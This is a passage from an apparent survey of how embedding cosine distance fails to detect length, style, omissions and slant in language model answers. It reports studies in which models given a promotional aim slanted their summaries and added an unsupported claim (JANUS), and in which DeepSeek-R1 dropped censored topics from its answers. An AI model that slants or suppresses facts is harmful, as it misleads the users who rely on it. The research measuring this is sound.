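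The word counts of the answer and the replies also explained only about 4% of the variation across questions in the cosine gap between real and shuffled pairs.

The five models may still give different answers. Like the deviation score in the audit of DeepSeek and Meta, this score compares each answer with a reference set, so two answers can both score 0.29 and lie far apart. An audit that measures the distance between the models' answers could find differences that this comparison misses. There was no independent ranking of the models' quality to check the scores against, so the models may also be about equally good.

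### Length and legal meaning

Length looks like a nuisance in the Reddit comparison, but in legal text it can carry information that readers care about. *LEXFLIP* (Baral, 2026) used a collection of 297 French-language insurance clauses that GPT-4 Turbo had simplified. Five law students had rated each simplified clause from 1 to 10 for how well it preserved the legal meaning.

The difference in length between the original and simplified clauses had a correlation of 0.641 with the average rating. The best semantic metric, a French version of BERTScore, reached 0.482, and the best sentence embedding reached 0.409. Only an LLM judge did better than length, at 0.755. These figures are averages over ten random splits of the data, each with 89 test clauses.

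This is because the students took off marks for each legal error, and the most common error was an omission, which usually makes a clause shorter. Word count therefore detects omissions fairly well in this collection, even though it doesn't measure legal content.

Length even has a higher correlation than the human benchmark of 0.597, which is the average correlation between one student's ratings and the mean of the other four. But a mean of several ratings is easier to predict than one person's opinion, and these students disagreed a lot. Three gave an average rating of 7.61, while the other two averaged 4.34.

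Baral's second test holds the wording nearly still and changes the meaning. It consists of 373 sentences from two Quebec statutes, each with one small edit that changes its legal force. Replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may), for example, turns a duty into a permission. On average the edited sentence and the original share 93% of their combined vocabulary. Let m be the metric, s the original sentence, s′ the edited one and u an unrelated sentence from the same statutes. The test then asks how much of the metric's range the edit uses up:

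margin = [m(s, s) − m(s, s′)] / [m(s, s) − m(s, u)]

The margin is 1 if a metric gives the edited sentence the same score as an unrelated one, and 0 if the edit doesn't change the score. For LaBSE, one of the sentence encoders, the three scores are 1.000, 0.972 and 0.292, so the margin is 0.028/0.708, or about 0.04.

| Measure | Correlation with students' ratings | Margin on reversed meanings |
|---|---|---|
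| LLM judge | 0.755 | 0.370 |
| Difference in length | 0.641 | 0.011 |
| BERTScore (FlauBERT) | 0.482 | 0.035 |
| LaBSE embedding | 0.409 | 0.039 |
| Entailment model | 0.395 | 0.670 |
| Multilingual E5 embedding | 0.358 | 0.034 |
| Shared vocabulary | 0.303 | 0.079 |

Length ranks second in correlation with human ratings and last in the other column. A researcher who relied only on that correlation would choose word count over every embedding, and would then accept a clause that means the opposite of the original. The embeddings do little better on this test, which is consistent with their results on reversed opinions and negations. Some edits are hard for nearly every measure to detect. Across 13 measures, swapping *assureur* and *assuré* (the insurer and the insured) moved the score by an average of only 3.5% of its range, while deleting a negation moved it by 33%.

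The entailment model's lead warrants some caution. Baral's set has no harmless rewordings, so it can't show whether the model responds to a change in the law or to any change. The model is certainly unsteady, since it gave an average probability of only 0.78 that a sentence implies itself. Many of the edits also resemble the contrasts such models are trained on. The embeddings' small margin wouldn't matter if harmless rewording moved the embeddings even less, but the tests on opinions make that unlikely.

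### Training that changes how a model writes

*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to train a small Qwen model to give more original answers. It measured originality as deviation, the cosine distance between the embedding of an answer and that of the nearest of 64 answers by the untrained model. Two of the training methods it tested, DGRPO and DARLING, rewarded the model directly for answers that were good, varied and far from what it used to write. The paper's own method, creative priming, left the answering model unchanged and trained a second model to write it a short hint for each request.

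| | Untrained model | DGRPO | DARLING | Creative priming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | – | 0.256 | 0.247 | 0.250 |
| Tokens per answer | 261 | 23 | 410 | 141 |
| Words per sentence | 12.9 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 20.9 |
| Answers with bold text | 81% | 0.5% | 88% | 40% |
| Answers with a list | 43% | 0.5% | 86% | 8% |
| Shift in function words | – | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.045 |

The deviations are within 0.01 of each other, although DARLING's answers are 18 times as long as DGRPO's. When asked to name one UFC fighter, the untrained model chose Conor McGregor. The other two models both chose Khabib Nurmagomedov, but DGRPO answered in a single line and DARLING wrote a small essay with bullet points.

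The last row of the table shows how far each model's use of words like "the" and "of" has shifted from the untrained model's, with 0 meaning no change. The frequency of these words depends little on the topic, and scholars have long used it to identify authors. Creative priming has the smallest shift, so Albalak and colleagues conclude that its deviation comes more from the content of the answers than from their style. Results from a separate classifier, which sorts answers by meaning, support this conclusion. It found about 45 distinct answers among 64 for creative priming, compared with 33 for DGRPO and 28 for DARLING.

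Still, creative priming cut the length of the answers by almost half and made the sentences much longer. Nobody rescored the answers at a common length, so it's unclear how much of the 0.25 would remain. This doubt is stronger for DGRPO, whose answers became 90% shorter. A reward based on cosine distance doesn't favor new ideas over new formats, so training may change the format if that is easier.

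### Recognizing a model by its habits

Models have recognizable styles without any such training. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers to the same prompts from each of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They trained an encoder on 10,000 answers from each to identify which chatbot wrote an answer, and tested it on the rest. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

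Much of this comes from vocabulary. A classifier was still 88.9% accurate with the punctuation removed and the words shuffled. ChatGPT tends to use "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tends to use "according to" and "based on". Formatting also helps. When Sun and colleagues replaced all the text with a placeholder and kept only the headers, lists and bold marks, a classifier was still 73.1% accurate.

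These accuracies don't measure how much style contributes to an ordinary cosine distance. Sun and colleagues trained their encoder on thousands of examples to find the features that separate the models, whereas a frozen encoder was not trained to do this. A small but consistent difference can allow near-perfect classification while hardly affecting the distance. The evidence that frozen encoders respond to style is more modest. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) reports correlations of roughly 0.13 to 0.21 between shifts in embeddings and features of Proust's and Yourcenar's style.

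Even a small difference in phrasing may be enough to affect an audit if it is consistent, since a test like Arbabi and Kerschbaum's will detect it given enough questions. This makes it more plausible that Claude's raised score on US topics came from style.

### How length moves an embedding

Pooling provides one route. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, treat the embedding of a text as the average of its sentences' embeddings, which is a simplification. Suppose a text has k sentences and the average cosine distance between two of them is C. The average distance between the whole text and one of its own sentences is then

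1 − √(1 − C × (k − 1)/k)

With ten sentences and C = 0.4, this is 1 − √0.64, or 0.2. So if one model replies with ten sentences and another repeats one of them word for word, the two answers are about 0.2 apart, even though they agree on everything they both say. If the ten sentences are more alike, with C = 0.1, the distance is about 0.05.

Length has the opposite effect when both answers are long. Assume that any two different sentences on a topic have a similarity of 0.6, whether they come from the same answer or not. The similarity between two answers of k sentences each is then 0.6k/(1 + 0.6(k − 1)), which leads to these distances:

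| Sentences in the two answers | Cosine distance |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.25 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.06 |

In all three rows the sentences are equally different from one another. Averaging cancels out what is particular to each sentence and keeps what they have in common, which is mostly the topic. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that mixing each vector with randomly chosen others always brings the set closer together, and that the effect grows with the number of vectors in each mixture.

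Real encoders process the whole text at once instead of averaging separate sentence embeddings, so Gao and colleagues tested the idea on one of them, BGE-large. They joined sentences from scientific papers in groups of ten. The more varied the sentences were, the further the embedding of the joined text lay from those of the individual sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The team argues that variety within a text matters more than its length. Earlier researchers had blamed length itself, and in particular the attention mechanism through which tokens influence one another. If Gao and colleagues are right, word count is only a rough guide to the problem, because 300 words on one point would behave like a shorter text, unlike 300 words on six points.

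*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) reports the most direct test of length effects in ordinary writing. Liu and Shu cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words and measured the average similarity between comments at each length. Between 10 and 150 words, it rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa, which isn't trained for sentence similarity, and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE-base, which is. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. The Reddit answer scores above also used mpnet, which may partly explain why length affected them so little.

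The effect of length was large enough to create a false finding. In an earlier study, Liu had reported that comments by conservative Reddit users became more alike after December 2022, after the release of ChatGPT, while liberal users' comments changed far less. The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. With DeBERTa, shorter comments look more diverse, so similarity fell for three years and then levelled off, and the end of the decline appeared as a rise in the statistical model. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed any influence of the original author, topic and date. The substitutes reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups.

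Encoders also limit input length. Liu's original analysis used at most 256 tokens of each comment. Under that limit, an average DARLING answer of 410 tokens would lose its last 154, and two answers with the same first 256 tokens but opposite conclusions could have a distance of zero.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), by contrast, compares 15 tasks and finds no systematic link between length and embedding diversity. Answers to one set of school maths problems and to a set of trick questions were both about 140 words long, but their diversity scores were 0.128 and 0.262. However, tasks like these differ in much besides answer length, so a comparison across tasks could easily hide an effect of length within each one.

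*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that output length doesn't account for the convergence between 12 models that wrote scientific hypotheses. For novel hypotheses, models with longer outputs repeated themselves more (correlations of 0.74 and 0.68 on two collections of papers), but length was only weakly related to a model's similarity to the others (0.32 and 0.27). For recovered hypotheses, length was more strongly related to similarity to the others (0.60 and 0.73), so the conclusion holds better for novel hypotheses.

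In the dispute over the Artificial Hivemind, Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewordings that lengthened answers tended to increase diversity less, with a rank correlation of −0.43 within models. The poet prompt shortened answers, so some of its extra diversity may come from brevity if the encoder they used places shorter answers further apart.

### Matching lengths

The simplest control is to ask every model for the same length, but the answers still vary. With a 50-word limit, the models' average Reddit answers ranged from 12 to 33 words. A limit also changes what an answer includes, because the model has to leave things out. A researcher looking for missing facts would then be studying omissions caused by the limit.

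Cutting the answers to a common length after they are written avoids that problem but can hide differences between them. In the congestion charge example, one reply left out the final clause, about the cost to low-income drivers. If the researcher cuts the full answer to the length of that reply, the two become identical. Caveats and conclusions often come at the end, so cutting tends to remove them first.

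Liu and Shu prefer to compare texts only within bands of similar length and then average the results. With five bands, the false difference between conservatives and liberals under DeBERTa shrank from 3.96 standard deviations to 1.09 and was no longer significant. This works when both groups have enough texts in every band. If one chatbot answers sensitive questions in a single sentence and the others write several paragraphs, hardly any of its answers can be matched with others of similar length, and the researcher would discard most of the evidence of the behaviour that prompted the audit.

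A variation on their experiment would keep all the answers. An auditor could cut copies of one model's long answers to the lengths of the other model's answers, then measure the distance between each original and its shortened copy. These distances would form a null distribution for length, which is the range of distances to expect when two answers differ only in where they stop.

### Adjusting the scores or the embeddings

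Regressing out length, as in the adjustment of BERTScore, keeps every answer but removes anything that varies with length. In the insurance clauses, the difference in length shares about 41% of its variance with the students' ratings (0.641 squared). A metric adjusted for length would miss that part of what the students noticed, which was presumably mostly omissions.

Whether that is a loss depends on why the answers differ in length. If one model writes longer answers on every subject, length is a confound. If a company's rule makes its model stop after one sentence, brevity is one of the rule's effects, and adjusting for length removes part of what the rule does. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) make a similar point in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, where they say that training teaches a model when to elaborate and when to stop, as well as what to say. They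 still control for length, because an encoder that averages over a long answer can dilute the answer's diversity. An auditor could report the distance with and without the adjustment, which would at least show how much the adjustment changes the result.

A straight line could also miss most of the relationship between length and similarity. When Liu and Shu centred the DeBERTa embeddings, a common correction that subtracts the average embedding from each one, similarity was 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150.

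Worse, centring can reverse a result. Liu and Shu reanalysed 293 short stories from a well-known experiment, in which writers who had seen an idea from an AI produced stories that were more alike. All three encoders showed this effect, but after the embeddings were centred and rescaled to length 1, all three showed the reverse, so that the AI-assisted stories seemed more varied. The AI-assisted stories lay closer to the average, so subtracting it left short remainders, and rescaling these magnified the differences between them. For example, the remainders (0.02, 0) and (0, 0.02) are less than 0.03 apart, but after rescaling they are about 1.4 apart, with a cosine distance of 1.

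### Rewriting answers in one style

A researcher can also have a language model rewrite all the answers in the same style before embedding them. Sun and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini and trained new classifiers on the results. The classifiers still identified the chatbot 91.4% of the time after paraphrasing and 91.8% after translation into Chinese. Summarizing each answer in one paragraph lowered accuracy to 58.1%.

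Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the models also differ in meaning. That is probably true in part, since a paraphrase keeps the choice of facts and examples. But it may also keep their order, the level of detail and roughly the length, which most people would call style, so paraphrasing is a weak control for style. Summarizing is a stronger control because it removes more, but it may also remove a fact that only one model mentioned.

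Rewriting also adds the rewriting model's own style. The answers would then share common phrases, which would probably bring their embeddings closer together, so the researcher would need a new null distribution, built from a single model's answers after rewriting. The rewriter might also tone down a loaded word or balance a one-sided sentence, which would be harmless in a study of factual conflict but would remove the differences that a study of framing is meant to measure.

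## Slanted and missing facts

Adjusting for length can hide an omission, and rewriting every answer in one style can hide a loaded phrase. A researcher looking for slant may therefore prefer to embed the answers as they are. This helps only if the distance grows noticeably when an answer leaves out a fact or presents it more favorably.

### One missing sentence, ten reworded ones

Suppose again that an encoder represents an answer as the average of its sentence vectors. The answer has ten sentences, each vector has length 1, and any two of them have a cosine of 0.5. An average points in the same direction as a sum, so sums are enough to find the cosine. Let S be the sum of all ten vectors and T the sum of nine, with one sentence missing:

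S · S = 10 × 1 + 90 × 0.5 = 55

T · T = 9 × 1 + 72 × 0.5 = 45

S · T = 9 × 1 + 81 × 0.5 = 49.5

cosine = 49.5 / √(55 × 45) = 0.995

Leaving out one sentence in ten gives a distance of about 0.005.

Now keep all ten sentences but reword each one, so that it has a cosine of 0.9 with its original. Assume that the changes are independent, meaning that no sentence's change resembles another's or anything in the original answer. A reworded sentence then has a cosine of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 with each of the other original sentences, and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405 with each of the other reworded ones. With W as the sum of the reworded vectors:

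S · W = 10 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.45 = 49.5

W · W = 10 × 1 + 90 × 0.405 = 46.45

cosine = 49.5 / √(55 × 46.45) = 0.979

Rewording produces a distance of about 0.021, four times that of the omission, although a reader learns the same facts from the original and the reworded version. The assumed cosine of 0.9 between each sentence and its rewording is generous, since the paraphrases in the turn-taking study averaged less. Rewording would produce less distance than the omission only if that cosine were above about 0.97 for each sentence.

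The same arithmetic gives distances for other changes to the answer.

| Change to the ten-sentence answer | Cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Put the sentences in a different order | 0 |
| Drop one sentence | 0.005 |
| Drop one sentence that has a cosine of only 0.2 with the others | 0.009 |
| Drop three sentences | 0.019 |
| Reword every sentence, each in its own way | 0.021 |
| Drop four sentences | 0.029 |
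| Reword every sentence with the same shift in tone | 0.163 |

An answer would have to lose four of its ten sentences before the omission added more distance than harmless rewording does. Omitting a caveat, even one on a rather different subject from the rest of the answer, adds less than half as much distance as the rewording (third row).

In the last row, each sentence changes as much as under independent rewording, but all the changes are in the same direction, so they add up in the average instead of mostly canceling out. A consistent promotional tone might have this effect, which would make the distance quite sensitive to framing. But consistent use of exclamation marks might have it too, and we couldn't distinguish the two from the distance alone.

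Real encoders don't simply average sentences. Sentence order can matter, one sentence can alter the vectors of the words around it, and an unusual sentence might get more weight than a routine one. The figures are therefore only a guide, but they show why the effect of a missing fact can easily be too small to distinguish from that of ordinary differences in wording.

### Which answer left the fact out

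Cosine distance is symmetric, because a · b equals b · a. So if one answer about the congestion charge mentions low-income drivers and another doesn't, the distance can't show which answer is incomplete or whether the extra fact is true. A deviation score can't reliably identify the incomplete answer either, because the outlier may be the one model that mentions an awkward fact.

An entailment model can show which answer is fuller, but its result applies to the whole answer and doesn't identify the missing fact. Finding that fact requires a list of facts to check each answer against.

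### Checking answers against six known facts

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested whether language models slant their summaries when given something to promote. The benchmark has 160 invented scenarios, such as a family choosing a health insurance plan. Each includes six facts, three in favour and three against. Twelve model configurations wrote two summaries of every scenario from the same facts in the same order. One prompt asked for a concise summary to help with the decision. The other gave the model a role and an aim, for example an enrolment specialist whose programme aimed to enrol more families. Neither prompt told the model to mislead.

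A small language model, Qwen3-8B, then read the six facts alongside the summary, which the researchers had split into sentences, headings and bullet points. For each piece, it listed the facts that the piece stated or clearly paraphrased. The selection score compares how many facts from each side survive:

selection = (favourable facts included / 3) − (adverse facts included / 3)

If the neutral summary contains all six facts, it scores 0. If the promotional summary omits one adverse fact, it scores 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The effect of the aim is the promotional score minus the neutral score, so a positive number means the promotional summary favours the institution more than the neutral one does.

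The same small model labelled the framing of each matched sentence, given its source fact and the institution's aim. The label was 1 if the wording favoured the aim, −1 if it worked against it and 0 if it was neutral. The framing score is the average label, and the effect is again the promotional summary's score minus the neutral summary's.

The average framing effect was 0.202, equivalent to one matched sentence in five moving up by one label. It was statistically significant for all twelve configurations. Favourable facts also moved forward. The ordering effect of 0.106 means that about one of the nine possible pairs of a favourable and an adverse fact switched so that the favourable fact came first. If an answer's embedding were simply the average of its sentence vectors, this reordering would produce no distance.

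The selection effect was close to zero, averaging about 0.006 across the twelve configurations, or roughly one extra adverse fact missing for every fifty summaries. The score understates how often facts went missing, because losses on the two sides cancel out. Of 1,920 neutral summaries, 62 lacked at least one fact, compared with 137 of the promotional ones.

Giannouris and colleagues conclude that checking whether facts are present would miss most of the distortion. That holds for their set-up, where a model is given six short facts and there is little reason to leave any out. When someone asks a chatbot an open question about Taiwan or congestion charging, the model selects from everything it has learned about the subject, and JANUS can't show how often those answers leave out something important.

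In the insurance example, both summaries included all six facts, but the promotional one slanted them. The neutral summary gave the maximum yearly cost as $8,900 and included a warning that costs could be unpredictable. The promotional one gave it as "just $8,900" and presented the lack of cover outside the plan's network as an "emergency safety net". It added that this restriction kept premiums low, which none of the six facts supports. An embedding distance between the two summaries would combine the effects of these changes with those of the promotional summary's cheerful heading and invitation to enrol.

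### How reliable the fact and framing labels are

The researchers checked 100 pieces of text by hand, making 600 decisions about whether a given fact was present. Qwen3-8B's answers matched theirs on 587, but most of the 600 were easy cases in which the fact was plainly absent. Of the 65 facts the researchers found, the model missed 11, often because a sentence had compressed a fact or merged two into one clause. Over whole summaries, it still found about 99% of the facts at least once, so many of its misses were probably repeat mentions.

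Framing was harder to label. The model's label matched the researchers' in 79 of 100 cases and was off by more than one step in only three. The sample contained about equal numbers of each model label, so 79% isn't an estimate of the model's accuracy across all the summaries. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the model rated the sentence as more favourable to the institution than the researchers did. If this bias were constant, it would cancel when one summary's score is subtracted from the other's, but not if the model were more lenient towards promotional language.

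The size of the effect also depends on the judge. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced Qwen3-8B as the judge, the framing effect rose from 0.185 to 0.294 for one model's summaries and from 0.234 to 0.315 for another's. The shift favoured the institution with both judges, so its direction is more certain than its size.

Human judgments gave the distortion scores some support. Two annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which prompt had produced which summary. They judged the promotional summary more flattering than the evidence warranted 56% of the time in the 25 pairs with the highest scores, and 14% of the time in the 25 with the lowest. Because the pairs came from the two extremes, this doesn't show how well the scores distinguish cases in between.

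JANUS therefore measures slant better than a single distance does, but it still needs a judge. It replaces one broad judgement with many narrow ones, which people can check individually. It also needs a complete list of facts, which an auditor of ordinary chatbot answers doesn't start with.

### Using a model's reasoning as the reference

The reasoning that some models write before answering can serve as a rough list. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* used DeepSeek-R1's reasoning this way. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara asked R1 in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics, each of which had at least one article suppressed by Chinese authorities. They then looked for words from the topic in the reasoning and in the final answer.

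Only 12 topics produced an error message or an empty reply. For another 72, the reasoning contained at least one word from the topic but the answer contained none. None of the 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the Maui wildfires and global warming, showed either pattern. Unlike a cosine distance, this check shows which text is missing something, because it looks for topic words that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer.

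The team also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's output as the expected answer. They compared it with R1's real answer using cosine similarity based on word counts rather than a neural encoder. The median similarity was above 0.5 in 11 of the 12 subject groups. As they acknowledge, these scores don't show what R1 left out, so they also listed the words in the expected answer that were missing from the real one. On specific events, "transparency" was missing for 52 topics and "fact" or "evidence" for 58.

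The published formula for the similarity measure gives a word that occurs in only one of the two texts a weight of log(2/2), which is zero, so the score would ignore missing words. The formula also gives shared words negative weights, although the paper describes all the weights as non-negative. The software probably used a common variant without these problems.

Some words on the lists may be missing for reasons other than suppression. The word missing most often was the one for "comment" or "review", which is what the prompt asked R1 to do. "Dimension", "objective" and "core" also ranked high. V3 may have repeated the planning language in R1's reasoning, which a finished answer would normally leave out. Lists from the 20 comparison topics would have helped to separate planning language from suppression, but the paper doesn't give any. The absence of words like "transparency" is more suggestive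 of suppression, though the answer may have used a synonym.

The method also can't detect a fact that the model suppresses in both its reasoning and its answer. It doesn't work when R1 skips the reasoning either, and Naseh and colleagues found that R1 usually does so in its censored answers.

### Measuring which way an answer leans

Direction matters for slant as well as for omission. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied how a user's choice of words affects the position a model takes, rather than how an answer presents its facts. They asked ten models about ten political issues, using pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Each answer received a stance score on a five-point scale whose ends represented the two sides of the issue.

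On average, the answers differed by 0.74 points in the direction of the user's terms. When the questions contained opposing assumptions instead, the difference was 1.14 points. Contested terms alone reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven openly available models and in 4.2% of pairs for three closed ones.

An embedding distance would show some change between the two answers in each pair, but it could be the same for a model that moved towards the user's position and one that moved away from it. An answer might also repeat the user's terms without changing its position, which would add distance. An auditor comparing different models should word each question in more than one side's political terms, because a difference found with one side's terms may not appear with the other's.

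Three language models scored the written answers. Their median score correlated at 0.85 with the consensus of human annotators on 200 answers. The average framing effects hardly depended on which judge the team used, but the share of reversals in the open models' written answers ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge. Average effects are safer to report than reversal rates, because a small disagreement between judges about an answer near the middle of the scale can decide whether it counts as a reversal.

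*When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (Islam, 2026) examined whether a framing score remains reliable after it has been used to choose texts. The study used climate messages that language models had written for different audiences, with 660 pairs for men and women and 1,980 for different age groups. One model proposed edits to make the messages in a pair more alike. A selection judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, rated differences in assertiveness, certainty, directness and warmth. The procedure kept only edits that lowered this rating, so the selection score was bound to improve.

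A judge model from Google's Gemma family, which took no part in the editing, rated the results on two measures for each of the two comparisons. The simplest editing rule, which always changed the less persuasive message, brought a clear improvement in three of the four cases. The exception was the average of the four ratings for gender, where the fall of 0.0098 could have been due to chance. Ratings from a second independent judge, Olmo, showed a clear improvement in all four cases. The improvements were tiny, however, with reductions mostly between 0.01 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 3 across the various editing rules.

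The two independent judges often disagreed about individual pairs, giving the same rating between 24.6% and 69.0% of the time, depending on the question. The choice of measure mattered even more. Edits designed to close the gap on a word-based persuasion score narrowed it, from 0.727 to 0.309 for gender in one version, but both judges found that the messages had become less alike in framing. Because two reasonable measures of slant can move in opposite directions, it is risky to validate an embedding distance against only one of them.

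Islam also compared the edited messages with their originals. The average embedding similarity was between 0.887 and 0.904 for all the editing rules, so it barely distinguished the rules. An entailment model often flagged possible changes in content. Such models are prone to false alarms, but at least one accepted edit had changed both the age group a message addressed and a substantive recommendation.

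### When a judge has to notice an absence

An obvious way to find omissions is to show a language model two answers and ask what is missing. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested the easiest version of this task in *AbsenceBench*. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave models both the original and the shortened text and asked for the missing lines. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its listed lines that were missing.

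The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2 out of 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 69.6. Three of the models also tried to find lines that the researchers had inserted rather than removed. They scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code, so comparing two long texts wasn't the main difficulty. Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single suppressed fact would be especially hard to find.

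Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism is partly to blame, because it links tokens to other tokens and a gap has no token to link to. When they put a visible marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by an average of 35.7%. But an auditor couldn't add a marker without already knowing where the gap was.

Much stronger models have appeared since. The AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed 71.2 as its top score in June 2026. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, has a May 2026 entry on its page *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)* with an average of 81.09 on the benchmark's validation portion, including 98.63 for poems, 100 for numbers and 44.65 for code. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is older than the 3.7 version, and the entry's label suggests that the system turned the comparison into computer code. A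 program can compare two lists of lines reliably, so the improvement probably came from the method rather than the model. The improvement wouldn't carry over to two answers that state the same facts in different words.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar weakness in models asked to review lists of acceptable answers. When two answers were missing from a list, the models recovered them only 10 to 15% of the time. GPT-5.1 suggested a missing item no more reliably than it suggested the same item when the list was complete.

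In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges on notes of medical consultations. The team, which runs a commercial judge, made pairs of notes identical except for one error. A judge succeeded if it gave the flawed note a lower score than the sound one, and guessing would give a success rate of 0.5. Eight versions of a judge, none with room for extended reasoning, had success rates between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

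Changing the task helped more than rewording the instructions. Fox and colleagues had one system list the facts in the consultation without seeing the note, then check the note for each fact. It flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of sound notes. A single prompt that followed the same procedure but allowed more reasoning flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of sound notes. These detection rates are still low, but the procedure replaces an open search for omissions with a check for each fact, much as JANUS does.

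Part of the difficulty is combining the answers to those questions. A simple version listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged a note if it lacked any of them. This wrongly flagged 98.7% of the sound notes, since no doctor writes everything down. But when notes were scored by the share of facts they covered, the flawed note scored below the sound one about 82% of the time. The checks had detected the omission, but flagging a note for any missing fact made them useless.

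### Matching sentences with an encoder

An encoder could do some of this checking without a judge by matching the answers sentence by sentence. In Qiu, Hu and colleagues' study of homogeneity, sentence matching agreed with readers' impressions of shared meaning more closely than whole-answer embeddings did.

Averaging the matches again makes the omission look small. In the ten-sentence example, nine of the original sentences have a perfect match in the shortened answer, and the omitted sentence's best match has a similarity of 0.5. The average distance is 0.05 from the original to the shortened answer and 0 in the other direction, or 0.025 overall. If every sentence is reworded instead, each best match has a similarity of 0.9 and the average distance is 0.10. Rewording still produces four times as much distance as the omission, as before.

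The individual matches are more useful. The lowest is 0.5 after the omission and 0.9 after the rewording, and the 0.5 appears only when the shorter answer is searched for matches to the fuller answer's sentences. Reporting the matches in each direction, instead of only an average, therefore shows which sentence has no counterpart and which answer lacks it.

This works in the example because one sentence is missing and the other nine are exact copies. Two real models organize their answers differently, so many sentences will lack a close counterpart, mostly for harmless reasons. One sentence may also cover two facts. A contradiction can be mistaken for a match, since encoders often place a sentence close to its negation.

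Sentence matching can help find missing facts, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of detecting slanted ones. A sentence that gives the maximum cost as $8,900 should very closely match one that gives it as "just $8,900", and the closer the match, the less likely anyone is to notice the added word.

Even for missing facts, the evidence is indirect. Qiu, Hu and colleagues measured general similarity of meaning and didn't remove known facts from answers, while JANUS used a language model for its matching. The medical notes would allow a direct test, because the researchers know which fact is missing from each one. An encoder would need to compare each note's sentences with a list of facts from the consultation. It would be worth using if it found at least a quarter of the omissions and flagged fewer than 3% of the sound notes.

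## How the choice of encoder changes the answer

A researcher testing the medical notes would also have to report which encoder they used, because another encoder could give quite different distances for the same texts. Part of that difference is just scale, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the researcher can correct for it. But an author's politics, dialect and language also affect the embeddings, and rescaling doesn't correct for that.

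### Where the scale starts

Unrelated texts often have a cosine similarity well above 0 because many encoders produce vectors that all point in similar directions, within a narrow cone. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, measured this in 38 encoders by averaging the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. The narrower the cone, the less the vectors cancel out and the longer their average is. The average vector's length ranged from 0.19 to 0.86 across the encoders.

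If every embedding has length 1, squaring the length of the average vector, μ, gives the average similarity of two random sentences:

average of (a · b) over all pairs = μ · μ = |μ|²

The last column of the table rescales a similarity of 0.8 so that 0 is the average similarity of a random pair and 1 still means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The formula is (0.8 − |μ|²) / (1 − |μ|²).

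| Encoder | Length of average vector | Average similarity of random pairs | A similarity of 0.8, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| bge-base-en | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| e5-small | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

A similarity of 0.8 is high for MiniLM but not much above chance for e5-small. Ren and colleagues deliberately included encoders that place even unrelated texts close together, so their figures show how much encoders can differ, not how much they typically do.

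Crowding can be even stronger in vectors taken from inside a language model. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average similarities above 0.90 between unrelated questions for several Qwen models. It subtracts each model's baseline before comparing models.

Within one encoder, this rescaling divides every distance by the same number, so it doesn't change ratios or t-tests. With or without rescaling, DeepSeek-R1 was about 2.5 times as far from its peers on the China questions as they were from one another. Crowding therefore doesn't undermine the audit's comparison, but it does make R1's score of 0.0561 incomparable with distances from other encoders.

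### A check for crowding in drug-safety reports

Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026) had to decide whether crowding was distorting their similarity scores in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*. They asked GPT-5.2 and human experts to judge whether a drug had caused a patient's symptoms in 723 reports to the US drug regulator. Both answered a standard list of questions, giving a score and a written reason for each. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the model's reasons and the experts' with the encoder paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base-v2.

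To check whether the encoder crowded its embeddings together, they compared reasons given for different questions, such as question 2, on timing, and question 10, on objective evidence, and found similarities of about 0.30 to 0.40. They concluded that the encoder spread its embeddings almost evenly and that no correction was needed.

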